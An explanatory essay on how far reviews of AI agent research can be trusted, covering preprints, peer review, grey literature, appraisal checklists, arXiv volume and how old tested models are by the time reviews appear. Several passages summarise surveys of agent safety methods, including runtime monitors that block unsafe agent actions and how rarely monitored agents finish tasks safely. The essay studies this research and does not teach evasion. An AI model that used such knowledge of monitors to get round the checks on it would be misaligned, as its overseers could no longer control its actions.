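# How reliable reviews of AI agent research are when the field moves faster than peer review

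## Research reviews and how work on AI agents is published

A research review, or research synthesis, summarises what earlier studies of a question show together. Those earlier studies, which each report their own data or experiment, are called primary studies. People who want to know what a field has found often read the review instead of the primary studies. This is reasonable when outside experts have scrutinised the primary studies and the findings hold long enough for someone to collect them. Both conditions are harder to meet in research on AI agents, because authors release much of the work before any journal or conference has vetted it, and companies often replace the systems studied before a review of them appears.

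An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools and choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. A coding agent with a bug to fix may search the files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and edit again, without a person choosing the steps. *Understanding AI Agents* (2026), a literature review in the journal *Mathematics*, lists five parts: the underlying model, a memory that carries information from step to step, a planning component that splits the task into subtasks, the tools, and the execution of actions. The review also notes that no definition of an AI agent is universally accepted and that studies differ widely in how they evaluate one. Two papers on "agents" may therefore be about different things. A test score measures the model, tools and instructions together, so a change to any of them can change the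 result.

### From experiment to reader

A company may announce a result in a blog post or technical report, where it chooses which tests to show. Researchers may post a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, on a server such as arXiv. They may also submit to a conference, which in computer science carries as much weight as a journal, or to a journal, where reviewers can ask for several rounds of changes. Many results take more than one of these routes in turn. Material published outside journals and conferences, such as company reports, blog posts and documentation, is called grey literature, and some reviews count preprints as grey literature too.

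*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for making agents safe, included 38 studies. Of these, 23 had passed peer review, a few of them at workshops, and 15 existed only as preprints. One of the studies covered the monitoring system ProbGuard, which was called Pro2Guard in an earlier arXiv version.

In peer review, an editor or conference committee sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the field, who judge whether the work is new, whether the method could answer the question, whether the comparisons are fair and whether the conclusions follow from the reported numbers. Reviewers work from the manuscript and do not normally rerun the experiments, inspect the raw data or look up every reference. Rerunning an agent experiment may not be feasible anyway, because model usage can be expensive and the company providing the model may have withdrawn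 the version the authors tested. Some computer science conferences add a separate stage in which volunteers try to run the authors' code, though authors can usually opt out.

A preprint server checks much less. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained that a volunteer moderator mostly glances at the title and abstract to see what the paper is about. New authors get a closer look, and a smaller fraction of papers go on hold for follow-up. Sigurðsson also cited multiple studies finding that most papers change little through peer review, which would make a preprint a fair guide to the final article, but he cautioned that inserting the word "no" is a tiny change and a very substantive one. A comparison of preprints with their published versions can also only cover papers that some journal or conference accepted, so it doesn't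 show how good the others are.

### Kinds of review

In a narrative survey, the authors choose the literature by their own judgement and arrange it by theme. The result can be perceptive, but readers cannot tell what the authors left out. A systematic review follows stated rules for finding, selecting and assessing sources, so others could repeat it. A multivocal review is a systematic review that includes grey literature as well as academic papers. It suits subjects on which practitioners publish outside academic venues.

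A meta-analysis statistically combines results from several studies into one estimate. It needs studies that measured roughly the same thing, and it is often the last stage of a systematic review. In a living review, researchers search again and revise the review on a stated schedule, labelling each version.

Dantas and colleagues compared their survey with the three earlier surveys closest to it in scope. All three were narrative, and none graded the strength of its evidence. Reviews also differ in what they mean by "systematic". *Understanding AI Agents* applies the word to a procedure that took the top 100 Google Scholar results for "AI agent" and "AI agents" and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to sort them into five themes. Others could repeat these steps, but Google Scholar's ranking takes citation counts into account, so the selection favours papers that are already prominent.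 The procedure also has no step for judging whether a paper's findings are sound.

### The steps of a systematic review

The survey by Dantas and colleagues shows the full sequence, including where it can go wrong. They followed PRISMA 2020, a guideline on what a systematic review should report. They surveyed ways to specify what an agent may do, verify its plans against that specification, and enforce the rules when a plan breaks them.

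A review begins with questions narrow enough to determine which papers belong. The survey has four, one of which is whether blocking an agent's unsafe actions one by one reliably makes its tasks end safely. The authors set the eligibility rules and search terms before searching but did not register the plan publicly. A paper had to be in English, date from 2022 to 2026 and concern the specification, verification, enforcement or monitoring of language-model agents that produce multi-step plans.

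The formal search ran from 20 to 29 May 2026 and used eight search strings across six databases, producing 71 records. One string consisted largely of the names of three systems, AgentSpec, AgentGuard and VeriGuard, and such a string is better at finding work the reviewers already know than work they do not. Supplementary searches for named systems and authors returned another 18 records, for a total of 89, but all 18 were duplicates.

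One reviewer, Pierre Dantas, then did all the screening. He excluded 24 of the 71 records based on their titles and abstracts, nine of them because they dealt with classical planning software that had no language model. He read the remaining 47 in full and excluded nine more, which left 38.

Extraction means recording the same items from every included study in a template. In this survey, the items included the type of method, the benchmark, the main results and the disclosed limitations. The next step, critical appraisal, means judging each source's quality and risk of bias using a stated list of questions. The survey's questions were whether the safety properties tested matched real risks, whether the controls and baselines were adequate, whether the evaluation went beyond toy settings and whether the authors reported failures. The survey rated six studies at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate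 risk and 12 at high risk. The other six made no empirical claim about verification to rate.

The survey synthesizes the results by describing the studies' findings rather than averaging them, because the studies reported in incompatible units. It grades its main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High certainty down to Very Low. Two of the nine claims were rated Moderate. The other seven were rated Very Low, which the survey explains as meaning that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures.

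A looser search, which ran to 30 August 2026, found four more studies. These had not gone through the formal protocol, so the review excludes them from its 38 studies and cites them only as corroboration.

Screening by one person invites error, and many reviews have two people screen independently and then measure how often they agree. Dantas and colleagues added such a check late, on 22 and 23 September. They had not kept the individual records from the first screening, so they ran the eight search strings again and got 37 records. Dantas and two co-authors each decided, from title and abstract, which of the 37 to include. They were unanimous on 32. The survey reports their agreement as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, a statistic that discounts the agreement to be expected from chance:

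κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Averaged over the records, 91% of pairs of raters agreed (P₀). About 62% of all votes were to include, so if everyone had voted at random in the same overall proportions, 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%, of pairs would have agreed (Pₑ). Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few records, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.96.

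A kappa of 0.81 is high, but it measures only how consistently the three raters applied the rules. A search can miss half the literature without lowering it, and something close to that seems to have happened here. All three raters accepted 20 papers that were already available at the time of the formal search, but only ten of those were among the survey's 38. The repeated search recovered only 13 of the 38. The raters unanimously rejected three of those 13 as ineligible, so Dantas reversed decisions he had made in May. The authors kept the three papers in the survey and disclosed the reversal. None of this is reassuring about the survey's coverage, but readers can know about it, as they could not with a narrative survey, because the survey had rules and its authors reported what happened when they tested them.

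### The volume of papers

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's own announcement of a new limit. From 1 October each submitter may send in two papers a month and have three active at any time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out new practices for authors who use AI tools. It followed other restrictions, among them a 2025 rule that review articles in computer science must pass peer review before arXiv will take them.

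Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed the strain on a fairly small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers. He said other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026, for the news site 404 Media). Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's submission cap because the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science is being done. The cap may also be easy to avoid because it applies only to the submitter. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Submissions rose again in the cap's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

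Computer science accounts for a large part of this. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 new computer science papers for the year, about 375 a day, plus 15,395 cross-listed from other subjects. The count for January 2025 was 8,432, up from 4,635 in January 2022 (*Article statistics for 2022*). At the 2025 rate, about 34,000 computer science papers would have appeared in the three months between the end of Dantas and colleagues' formal search and the end of their looser one. Only a fraction would concern agents, and reviewers would have to find those among the rest.

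Submissions to arXiv have grown fastest in its artificial intelligence category, cs.AI. They rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled, as 闻 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Gault applies the sixfold figure to all of computer science. This is very unlikely to be right, because six times the January 2025 count is over 50,000 papers, more than all of arXiv received in September 2026. A review that took the number from Gault's article without checking arXiv's own figures would repeat the error.

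### What to ask of a claim in a review

Dantas and colleagues highlight a finding from a simulation in which agents handled customer transactions. A safety monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

The finding's reliability depends on whether its source is sound, the result is still current, the citation is accurate, and the support is independent. The finding comes from a single peer-reviewed study, which the survey rates at moderate risk of bias. The study used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and newer agents may react differently when a monitor blocks them. To be sure the citation is accurate, a reader has to find the two percentages in the original paper. No other team has replicated the figures, so later papers that repeated them would add no evidence.

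Finally, the results compared in a review may not be comparable. Dantas and colleagues cite, as corroboration, a benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of the tasks while obeying every safety constraint. No monitor was blocking the agent's actions in that test, so an average of the two percentages would be meaningless.

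## Which sources reviewers admit

Reviewers decide early which kinds of source may count as evidence, and this limits what they can find. Recent reviews of AI agents differ widely in what they admit. One admits blog posts and videos, two admit only peer-reviewed work, and one admits preprints but words claims from them more cautiously.

### A review that admits grey literature

Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, reviewed systems in which several agents with different roles write software together. They searched five academic databases in June 2025 and three web search engines in September. They chose a multivocal review, which includes non-academic sources, because companies do much of this work and describe it in blogs and reports.

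The review's abstract gives 114 sources, but its account of quality appraisal ends with 74 peer-reviewed papers and 37 grey sources, which makes 111. The other three are grey sources added by snowballing, which means following the references and citations of sources already found. Snowballing also supplied 41 of the 74 academic papers. It catches work that a search string misses, though it favours papers that other authors already cite. Full-text reading had left 39 grey sources, of which appraisal removed two. Nearly half of the 39 were blog posts (18), and another nine were papers on arXiv. The rest were five technical reports, a handbook, and two each of YouTube videos, news articles and media posts.

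The review's labels are less reliable than its sums. Of the 74 entries its source list labels "peer-reviewed", nine are arXiv preprints, one is a preprint on OpenReview, one is an anonymous submission still under review, and one is a University of Waterloo document with no venue. Two works appear twice. Without the duplicates and the items that lack a peer-reviewed venue, 61 works remain. The grey-literature half of the list also contains arXiv papers, so whether a preprint counted as peer-reviewed seems to have depended on which search found it.

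Rasheed and colleagues report that 35.09% of their sources come from industry and 57.02% from academia, but these figures mostly reflect how the sources were published. The first is 40 out of 114, which is the number of grey sources, although these include preprints by university researchers. The second is 65 out of 114, a total one gets only by adding the 54 academic and 11 industrial papers they counted among the peer-reviewed entries.

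The written criteria required an evaluation on a benchmark or on other measurable programming tasks, and excluded opinion pieces and news articles that lacked methodological detail or evidence. Some of the admitted sources don't seem to meet these criteria, such as a press release from the company Reply launching a software service, and a video whose title calls a coding model "Insanely Powerful, Fast, & Free!". Only 52 of the 114 sources used a benchmark.

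The review gives every source it includes the same weight. The most common reason it finds for using several agents is better performance, which appears in 12 of the 114 sources, and a vendor's assertion adds as much to that count as a controlled comparison. The review may also count some evidence twice. Its criteria specified primary studies, but nine entries have "survey" or "literature review" in their titles, and a survey may repeat the results of other papers on the list.

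### Appraising what nobody has peer-reviewed

*Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* (2019) notes that the standard guidelines for systematic reviews in software engineering did not explicitly discuss grey literature. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) addresses this omission with advice on every phase of a multivocal review, from planning to reporting.

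Rasheed and colleagues took their checklist for grey sources from these guidelines. It has twelve questions, such as whether the publisher is reputable, whether the author has experience in the field, whether the conclusions are free from bias and whether data support them. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and they keep a source if its average is at least 0.5.

Averaging lets good answers make up for bad ones. A document scores zero on three of the twelve questions if its publisher has a strong interest in the conclusion, its data do not support that conclusion, and its outlet exercises little control over what appears. With full marks on the other nine, it still averages 0.75 and passes comfortably. A well-known company can earn most of those nine marks by naming its engineers, dating the document, stating an aim and citing some references. The peer-reviewed papers had a separate checklist,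 but all 74 stayed in the review even though their scores ranged from poor to excellent.

The *AACODS Checklist* (Tyndall, 2010) is another set of questions, grouped under authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. The appraiser answers yes, no or unsure, and the answers are not combined into a total score that could obscure a weak one.

Suppose a company that sells an agent framework publishes a guide to building multi-agent systems with it. The guide reports that a team of agents completed 30% more tasks than a single agent on the company's internal test.

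| Heading | What an appraiser can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The engineers give their names, built the product and have published before. | Whether they are as good at testing as at building |
| Accuracy | The guide has a clear aim and describes the test in a paragraph. It has had no peer review. | Whether the comparison was fair and the 30% is right |
| Coverage | The guide states that the test covered research tasks only. | How the design performs on other work |
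| Objectivity | The company sells the framework, and the guide makes this obvious. | Whether the company ran other tests that went worse |
| Date | The guide carries a date. | Whether the current product behaves the same way |
| Significance | Many developers follow the guide. | Whether they are right to |

Every answer in the middle column would be the same even if the true improvement were zero, because the questions are only about the document and the people behind it. To check the reported improvement, someone would need the tasks, model versions, settings, number of runs and logs. It would be better still for someone else to repeat the test and give the single agent as much computation as the team.

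The introduction to Tyndall's AACODS checklist advises appraising unpublished studies with the same tools as published ones. A reviewer following that advice would use AACODS for the guide's general recommendations but assess its test like any other experiment, first asking whether the comparison was fair.

Reviewers who use the checklist still have to decide what counts as grey. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) drew on 321 sources to design a set of rules for organisations made up of agents. They appraised 119 of the sources with AACODS, the grey-literature checklist, and the rest with tools for systematic reviews, qualitative studies and quantitative studies. They also describe 74.8% of the 321 as peer-reviewed, which leaves about 81 that are not. At least 38 sources must therefore have been appraised as grey literature and also counted as peer-reviewed. This is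 probably because the peer-reviewed total includes a tier labelled "secondary/standards", which makes up 17.8% of the sources. Standards bodies such as ISO put their texts through committees and consultation, but they do this to reach agreement on requirements, which is different from peer review of a study.

### Reviews that admit only peer-reviewed work

Excluding grey literature avoids these difficulties but creates others. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed the use of agents across software development, from gathering requirements to maintenance. It admitted only journal articles, conference papers and book chapters that presented a working proof of concept. Of 1,609 records from four databases, it kept 92 studies, 79 of them academic and 13 conducted in an industrial setting.

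The review concedes that its rule "entails an information loss", because industrial practice often appears in grey literature before anyone publishes it formally. This loss bears on one of its main conclusions, that companies first adopt agents for testing. The review found five industrial studies of testing and none of coding. It argues that test results give an agent something definite to check its work against, whereas coding requires the agent to cope with large, old and poorly documented codebases.

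That may be right, but the count for coding would also be zero if companies used coding agents heavily and wrote about them only on their own websites. Under this admission rule, the review covers only what companies publish in academic venues, which may be a poor guide to what they do.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues also used language models for much of the screening. Two models assessed each record separately and, if they disagreed, exchanged arguments for up to three rounds. If they still disagreed, the record was kept. The models excluded 669 records over two stages. The researchers then read 50 exclusions from each stage, found one mistake among the 100, and estimated that the models had wrongly excluded about seven relevant papers in all.

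The sample is too small to be so reassuring. The first stage excluded 531 records, and the authors found no mistakes in the 50 they sampled. By a common rule of thumb, finding no errors in a sample of n is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n, which here is 6%. At that rate, the first stage alone could have missed as many as 32 papers, compared with the 92 the review included.

The same kind of rule removed most of the evidence from *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of work on how laws, institutions and companies should control agents. Raji and Bashir narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 54 relevant items, then dropped the 33 that had not passed peer review, leaving 21.

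The 21 remaining papers consist mostly of argument. Raji and Bashir label 15 of them conceptual or theoretical, some with a legal analysis or a technical proposal as well. Most of the others are purely legal or technical, and only one is labeled empirical, a study of how practitioners view the governance of agents in business processes. The venues include the FAccT and AIES conferences on the social effects of computing, several IEEE outlets, a workshop, some small journals, and the law reviews of Notre Dame, Fordham and Mitchell Hamline. A review based on these papers can describe proposals for governing agents, but it can provide very little evidence of how any of them has worked.

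The law reviews fit the rule poorly. Students edit most American law reviews and usually choose the articles, so a paper can appear in one without expert review. The papers may still be careful and useful. Their admission suggests that in practice the rule sorted sources by type of venue, and that a detailed report from a government or research institute would have failed it.

The paper also cites kinds of source that its selection process excluded. The introduction cites the consultancy KPMG for a rise in the share of organisations deploying agents from 11% to 42% during 2025, and the research firm MarketsandMarkets for a forecast that the market will reach $93.2 billion by 2032. It also cites PwC and Gartner. The findings devote a section to Singapore's governance framework for agents, a government document, and cite an OpenAI white paper on what developers should do. Each of these sources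 might deserve a place, but none went through the selection process that excluded the 33 rejected items.

### What peer review changes

Reviewers who admit only peer-reviewed work assume that acceptance is a good indicator of a paper's quality. The machine learning conference NeurIPS tested how repeatable its decisions are by sending 10% of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. They estimate that repeating the review process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers, which is similar to the result of an earlier experiment in 2014.

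The second figure is much larger than the first because the committees rejected most submissions. Together, the two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. If the disagreements split evenly, each committee accepted 11.5% of papers that the other rejected, and both accepted another 11.5%. Two committees that accepted papers at random at this rate would disagree on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or about 35%, of them. The actual committees disagreed on 23%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 1 − 0.23/0.35, or roughly 0.35.

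So the committees did much better than chance, but different reviewers would have accepted many of the rejected papers. Those papers may stay on arXiv as preprints, so a review that excludes preprints will miss some work that is about as good as the work it includes.

*Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) summarises several studies that compared preprints with their published versions. One found only minor differences in authorship and references. Another found that nearly half of the medical preprints cited in leading medical journals differed from the final article in title, data or conclusions. That measure treats a reworded title the same as a changed result, so it gives little idea of how often the findings changed.

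Miura and Sakata cite a third comparison, of COVID-19 studies, for two claims that are hard to reconcile. Early in their paper, they cite it to show that experts judged preprints and articles broadly alike. Later, they cite it to show that the two versions differed substantially in results and interpretation. Much of this evidence is biomedical, and none of it deals with AI agents.

Peer review also misses plain errors. Raji and Bashir thank reviewers for comments on their draft, yet the paper dates ChatGPT's public release to 2021, a year too early. Reviewers have also approved other papers containing fabricated references. They can more easily notice a missing baseline or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, because these are visible in the manuscript. Readers can rarely check whether reviewers noticed such problems in a given case, since many venues do not publish the reports.

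A review that admits only peer-reviewed articles can still rely on unreviewed work, because those articles may base claims on preprints. Miura and Sakata studied a set of long-established journals, mainly in biology and medicine, and found that at the peak nearly 19% of articles cited at least one preprint that no journal had published within two years of its posting.

### Admitting preprints with a warning

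Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) set separate rules for different kinds of source in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, their review of the safety, oversight, transparency, privacy and regulation of agents. The review is itself a preprint, dated 22 September 2026. For claims about what a method does or how well it performs, they rely on peer-reviewed papers by default. They cite a preprint if it makes a significant contribution and they could find no reviewed version, or if it is still the main version of an influential work. In both cases they attribute the claim to the preprint's authors and do not state it as established.

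Attributing a preprint's findings to its authors lets reviewers include newer work with little effort, but readers can easily miss the warning that the work hasn't been refereed. Academic writers also attribute published findings to their authors, so "they found that the defence works" reads the same whether or not anyone refereed the paper. Readers have to look up each reference to tell. A word such as "preprint" beside the claim would be a clearer warning.

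Some of the preprints that a review admits will pass peer review later. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted citations to preprints in a related kind of document, the comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and individuals send to US regulators. The 2,664 comments, on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, cited research 4,451 times. In 1,867 of those cases (41.9%), the cited work was still a preprint on the day the comment was submitted. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but the differences between types of commenter were not significant after adjusting for comment length and repeat commenters.

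Those citations pointed to 921 distinct preprints, of which 401, or 43.5%, later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Earlier research found a figure of up to 66% for computer science preprints, and Tran and colleagues think the gap is probably because the cited preprints had less time to be published. People who comment on a new rule tend to cite new work, and a preprint that is a few months old may still be under review. Some of the other 520 have probably failed peer review, others are waiting, and others may never have been submitted. The 43.5% therefore doesn't measure how many of the preprints are reliable, and it should rise as the newest ones age.

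Publication is also harder to detect than it sounds, because a paper may change its title and nobody may link the two versions. By arXiv's own records, 46.5% of its preprints have appeared in a journal. Miura and Sakata looked for missing links by comparing titles. They treated a preprint and an article as the same work if both had the same first author and the titles scored above 0.3 on a measure of overlap:

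Dice similarity = 2 × (words the titles share) / (total words in both titles)

Adding these matches and excluding preprints posted after 2022, to allow time for publication, brought the arXiv share to 69.6%. The threshold for a match is low. Two ten-word titles that share four words score 0.4, and two different papers on language-model agents by the same researcher could easily score that high. The true share for arXiv as a whole probably lies between the two figures, and the share for papers on agents could be different.

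### Evidence from companies

Companies that build agents have data that nobody else has, including what customers use the agents for, how often tasks fail, and how models behaved in tests before release. University researchers cannot reconstruct most of this from outside. A review that excludes company documents on principle loses the best evidence on some questions. For example, the row for industrial coding is empty in the review by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues.

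Companies also choose which of these data to publish, and readers cannot tell what the unpublished data would show. A company that ran five tests and published only the two that went well could mislead readers without making a false statement.

When businesses cited their own staff's research in the comments to US regulators, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% when universities cited their own. Tran and colleagues present this result as exploratory, and it rests on only 117 business citations. Businesses cited themselves less often than universities did, with their own work making up 15.6% of the research works they cited, compared with 40.3% for universities.

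Academic authors also have interests, which checklists written with vendors in mind can miss. The grey sources that Rasheed and colleagues admitted include a preprint about CodePori, a multi-agent system for writing software. All five reviewers also co-wrote the preprint. It may well meet their criteria, but they were appraising their own paper with a checklist that includes whether the conclusions are free from bias. A reviewer from another team should have scored it.

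A company document usually gives reviewers good evidence of how a product works, which tests the company says it ran and what it advises customers to do. An admission that the product failed also deserves some weight, since the company had reason to leave it out. A claim that the product beats its rivals needs an independent test.

Syed and colleagues cite official policy documents for a government's stated position and never as evidence about outcomes. They have no separate rule for company documents, but their rule for policy documents would also work for the imagined vendor's guide. A review could cite the guide for how the company builds teams of agents, but would need another source to support the 30%.

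## How old the evidence is when a review appears

A review's rules about which studies to include also affect the age of its evidence. Evidence about a model starts to age when a company releases the model, which may be long before anyone tests it. It keeps ageing while researchers write up the test, a journal considers the paper and the reviewers compile the review.

### Model age at publication

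In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) measured the age of the models in 1,845 publications that compared general-purpose language models with each other, with people or with a benchmark. The publications appeared between 2023 and 28 November 2026, and 88% were journal articles. Gabashvili counted the days from a model's release to the publication's first appearance online, using the newest model if a publication tested several.

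The median age was 474 days, or nearly 16 months. It was 218 days for preprints, 504.5 for journal articles and 509 for conference papers. The conference figure is the least reliable because it comes from only 77 papers. Two-thirds of these date from 2026, when the median was 761 days, compared with less than 370 in the three earlier years. The figure is also weak evidence about the large machine learning conferences that publish much of the research on agents.

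Gabashvili also checked whether each publication appeared after the release of a successor to the model it tested, meaning a later model in the same line or from the same provider. Among publications where a successor could be identified, the share was 68.9% in 2023 and 97% in 2026. The 2026 figure leaves out 21 publications with no identifiable successor. If all of them tested a model that had not yet been replaced, the share would be 94%.

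Median model age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. Some of the early rise was unavoidable, since a model released in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, could be at most 13 months old in a 2023 publication. In 2025, a tenth of publications had no model less than 996 days old. By 2026, that threshold had risen to 1,295 days, about three and a half years.

That tail may explain why another study, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), found no levelling off. It used the mean, which very old models pull upwards. Among medical papers that named a model in the title or abstract, the mean age rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. It would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families. Researchers are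 moving to newer models, but more slowly than companies release them.

Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) also studied medicine. According to Gabashvili, they examined 5,343 papers that named a specific generative AI model. The newest model in each had a median age of 14.2 months, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The 1,426 health-related publications in Gabashvili's sample have the same median. The match is a useful check on the method, but the two findings are not independent, because both samples draw on the same medical literature and probably share many papers.

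Health-related work makes up 77% of Gabashvili's sample, but this does not seem to inflate the result. The median is higher for the whole sample than for the health-related part, so it must be higher still for the other 419 publications.

A more serious limit is that these studies measured only the age of the models. An agent also has tools and instructions, which its developers can change without changing the model. Researchers who study agents may also choose different models from other researchers. Bin Tareaf and colleagues divided the medical literature into 14 areas and found that the same model family was the most used in every area except agentic systems. The ages found for medicine as a whole may therefore be too high or too low for agents.

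### Why faster peer review would not be enough

A journal article's model age has two parts:

age at publication = age at manuscript receipt + time from receipt to publication

Turner's (2026) blog post *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* discusses a *PLOS One* article reporting that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The AI was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The journal received the manuscript in December 2025, 19 months after that release, and published it in April 2026, 23 months after the release. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the article would have described a superseded model even if the journal had accepted the manuscript on the day it arrived.

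The model studied in a paper usually ages more before the journal receives the paper than between receipt and publication. This was true of 77.4% of the 545 journal articles for which Gabashvili could separate the two periods. The median model age at receipt was 299 days, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. These do not add up to the overall median of 504.5 days because medians generally don't add, and because two-thirds of the journal articles had no usable receipt date.

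An identifiable successor existed for 538 of these articles, and 494 of them (92%) appeared after its release. For 398 of those 494 (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. If journals had published every manuscript on the day they received it, the share appearing after a successor's release would have been 74% instead of 92%.

These figures probably understate the effect of peer review, because the receipt date is when the article reached the journal that published it. If other journals rejected it first, the months it spent with them count as time before receipt. Faster review at every journal would therefore help more than the calculation suggests, but Gabashvili's data cannot show how much more.

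Preprints tested newer models than journal manuscripts did, even before journals began processing the manuscripts. The median model age was 218 days when preprints were posted and 299 days when journals received manuscripts. Gabashvili estimated a mean difference of 109 days after adjusting for the year and for how she found the publications. The difference was no longer significant in a fuller analysis that also adjusted for which model each study tested. Because a model's age depends partly on its release date, that last adjustment may remove much of the difference being studied.

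The evidence that careful research takes longer is weak. The models in studies with human assessors had a median age of 314.5 days when the paper was received or posted, compared with 261 days in studies with automated assessment, but the difference could be due to chance. Gabashvili could classify the assessors in only 40% of cases.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the age of the evidence mainly to researchers' choice of model. They found that randomised trials used models about 14 months older than those in most other kinds of study. Of the trials, 62% used a model from a family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, the trials' models were no older than those in other studies, though there were only 22 such trials.

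It is hard to tell whether a trial tested an old model because of the team's choice or because of delay. A team that planned a trial in 2023 might have picked GPT-3.5 because it was current. If the trial took two years, the team would have published results on a discontinued model family, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues would have attributed this to model selection. Their suggestion would help in either case, because researchers could design a trial so that they can replace the model, for example by committing to the newest version available when they register the trial.

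### The review's own delay

The time between a review's search and its publication adds a further delay. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) included 71 studies of language models in health care, the latest from July 2025. Its newest evidence was therefore at least five months old when it appeared, on top of the age the models had already reached when the studies were published. More than half of the studies date from 2023 or 2024.

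To see how the delays add up, suppose a journal article that tests a model of median age appears on 15 May 2025. Reviewers run their search on 15 June 2025, the same month that Rasheed and colleagues searched academic databases, and post the review on 15 April 2026. The second column is for a preprint posted on the same day as the article, also testing a model of median age.

| Stage | Journal article | Preprint |
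|---|---:|---:|
| Model release to the study's appearance | 504.5 days | 218 days |
| Study's appearance to the search | 31 days | 31 days |
| Search to the review's appearance | 304 days | 304 days |
| Model age when the review appears | 839.5 days | 553 days |

The journal article's model came out in late December 2023 and is almost 28 months old when the review appears. The preprint's model is about 18 months old. Gabashvili's medians for 2025 alone would give higher totals, 899 days for the journal article and 642 for the preprint, but the 2025 median for preprints is based on only 17 papers.

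Admitting preprints saves more than nine months in this example because it lets the reviewers include a study of a newer model. Finding an early preprint of the same journal article would save nothing, because its model would be just as old in April 2026. Admitting preprints also doesn't shorten the review's own delay, the 335 days between the study's appearance and the review's, which makes up 40% of the total for the journal article and 61% for the preprint. Scheduled updates can shorten that delay.

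The example follows one of the newest studies a search could find, so most of a review's evidence will be older. People also keep reading a review after it appears. Someone who opened this one in April 2027 would read about a model more than three years old.

The same delay matters more if researchers abandon models sooner. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked how often scientists used 62 language models in their research. She defined a model's lifespan as how long its use stayed above half its peak, and found that lifespans were 23% shorter with each later release year. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have about 46% of its lifespan (0.77³). The estimate may exaggerate the decline because it covers only models whose use had already peaked, and a recent model could qualify only by peaking quickly. However, the result held when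 Trišović restricted the analysis to models above a minimum age.

### Which findings expire

A newer model does not by itself make an older finding false. If GPT-4o failed half the tasks in a 2024 test, that remains true of GPT-4o under those conditions. But the result becomes misleading when someone uses it to describe current systems.

Authors often invite this reading. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, coding, law, education and science. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. They compared each paper's model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of model capability, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

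Most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or authors who report dates also tend to use newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests on newer models, and they caution that a study's distance from the frontier does not measure how far its findings are from the truth.

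Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites a study of AI therapy as an example of outdated research. The study tested models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku and found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The models' age is a good reason to repeat the study, but it isn't evidence of how newer models would behave.

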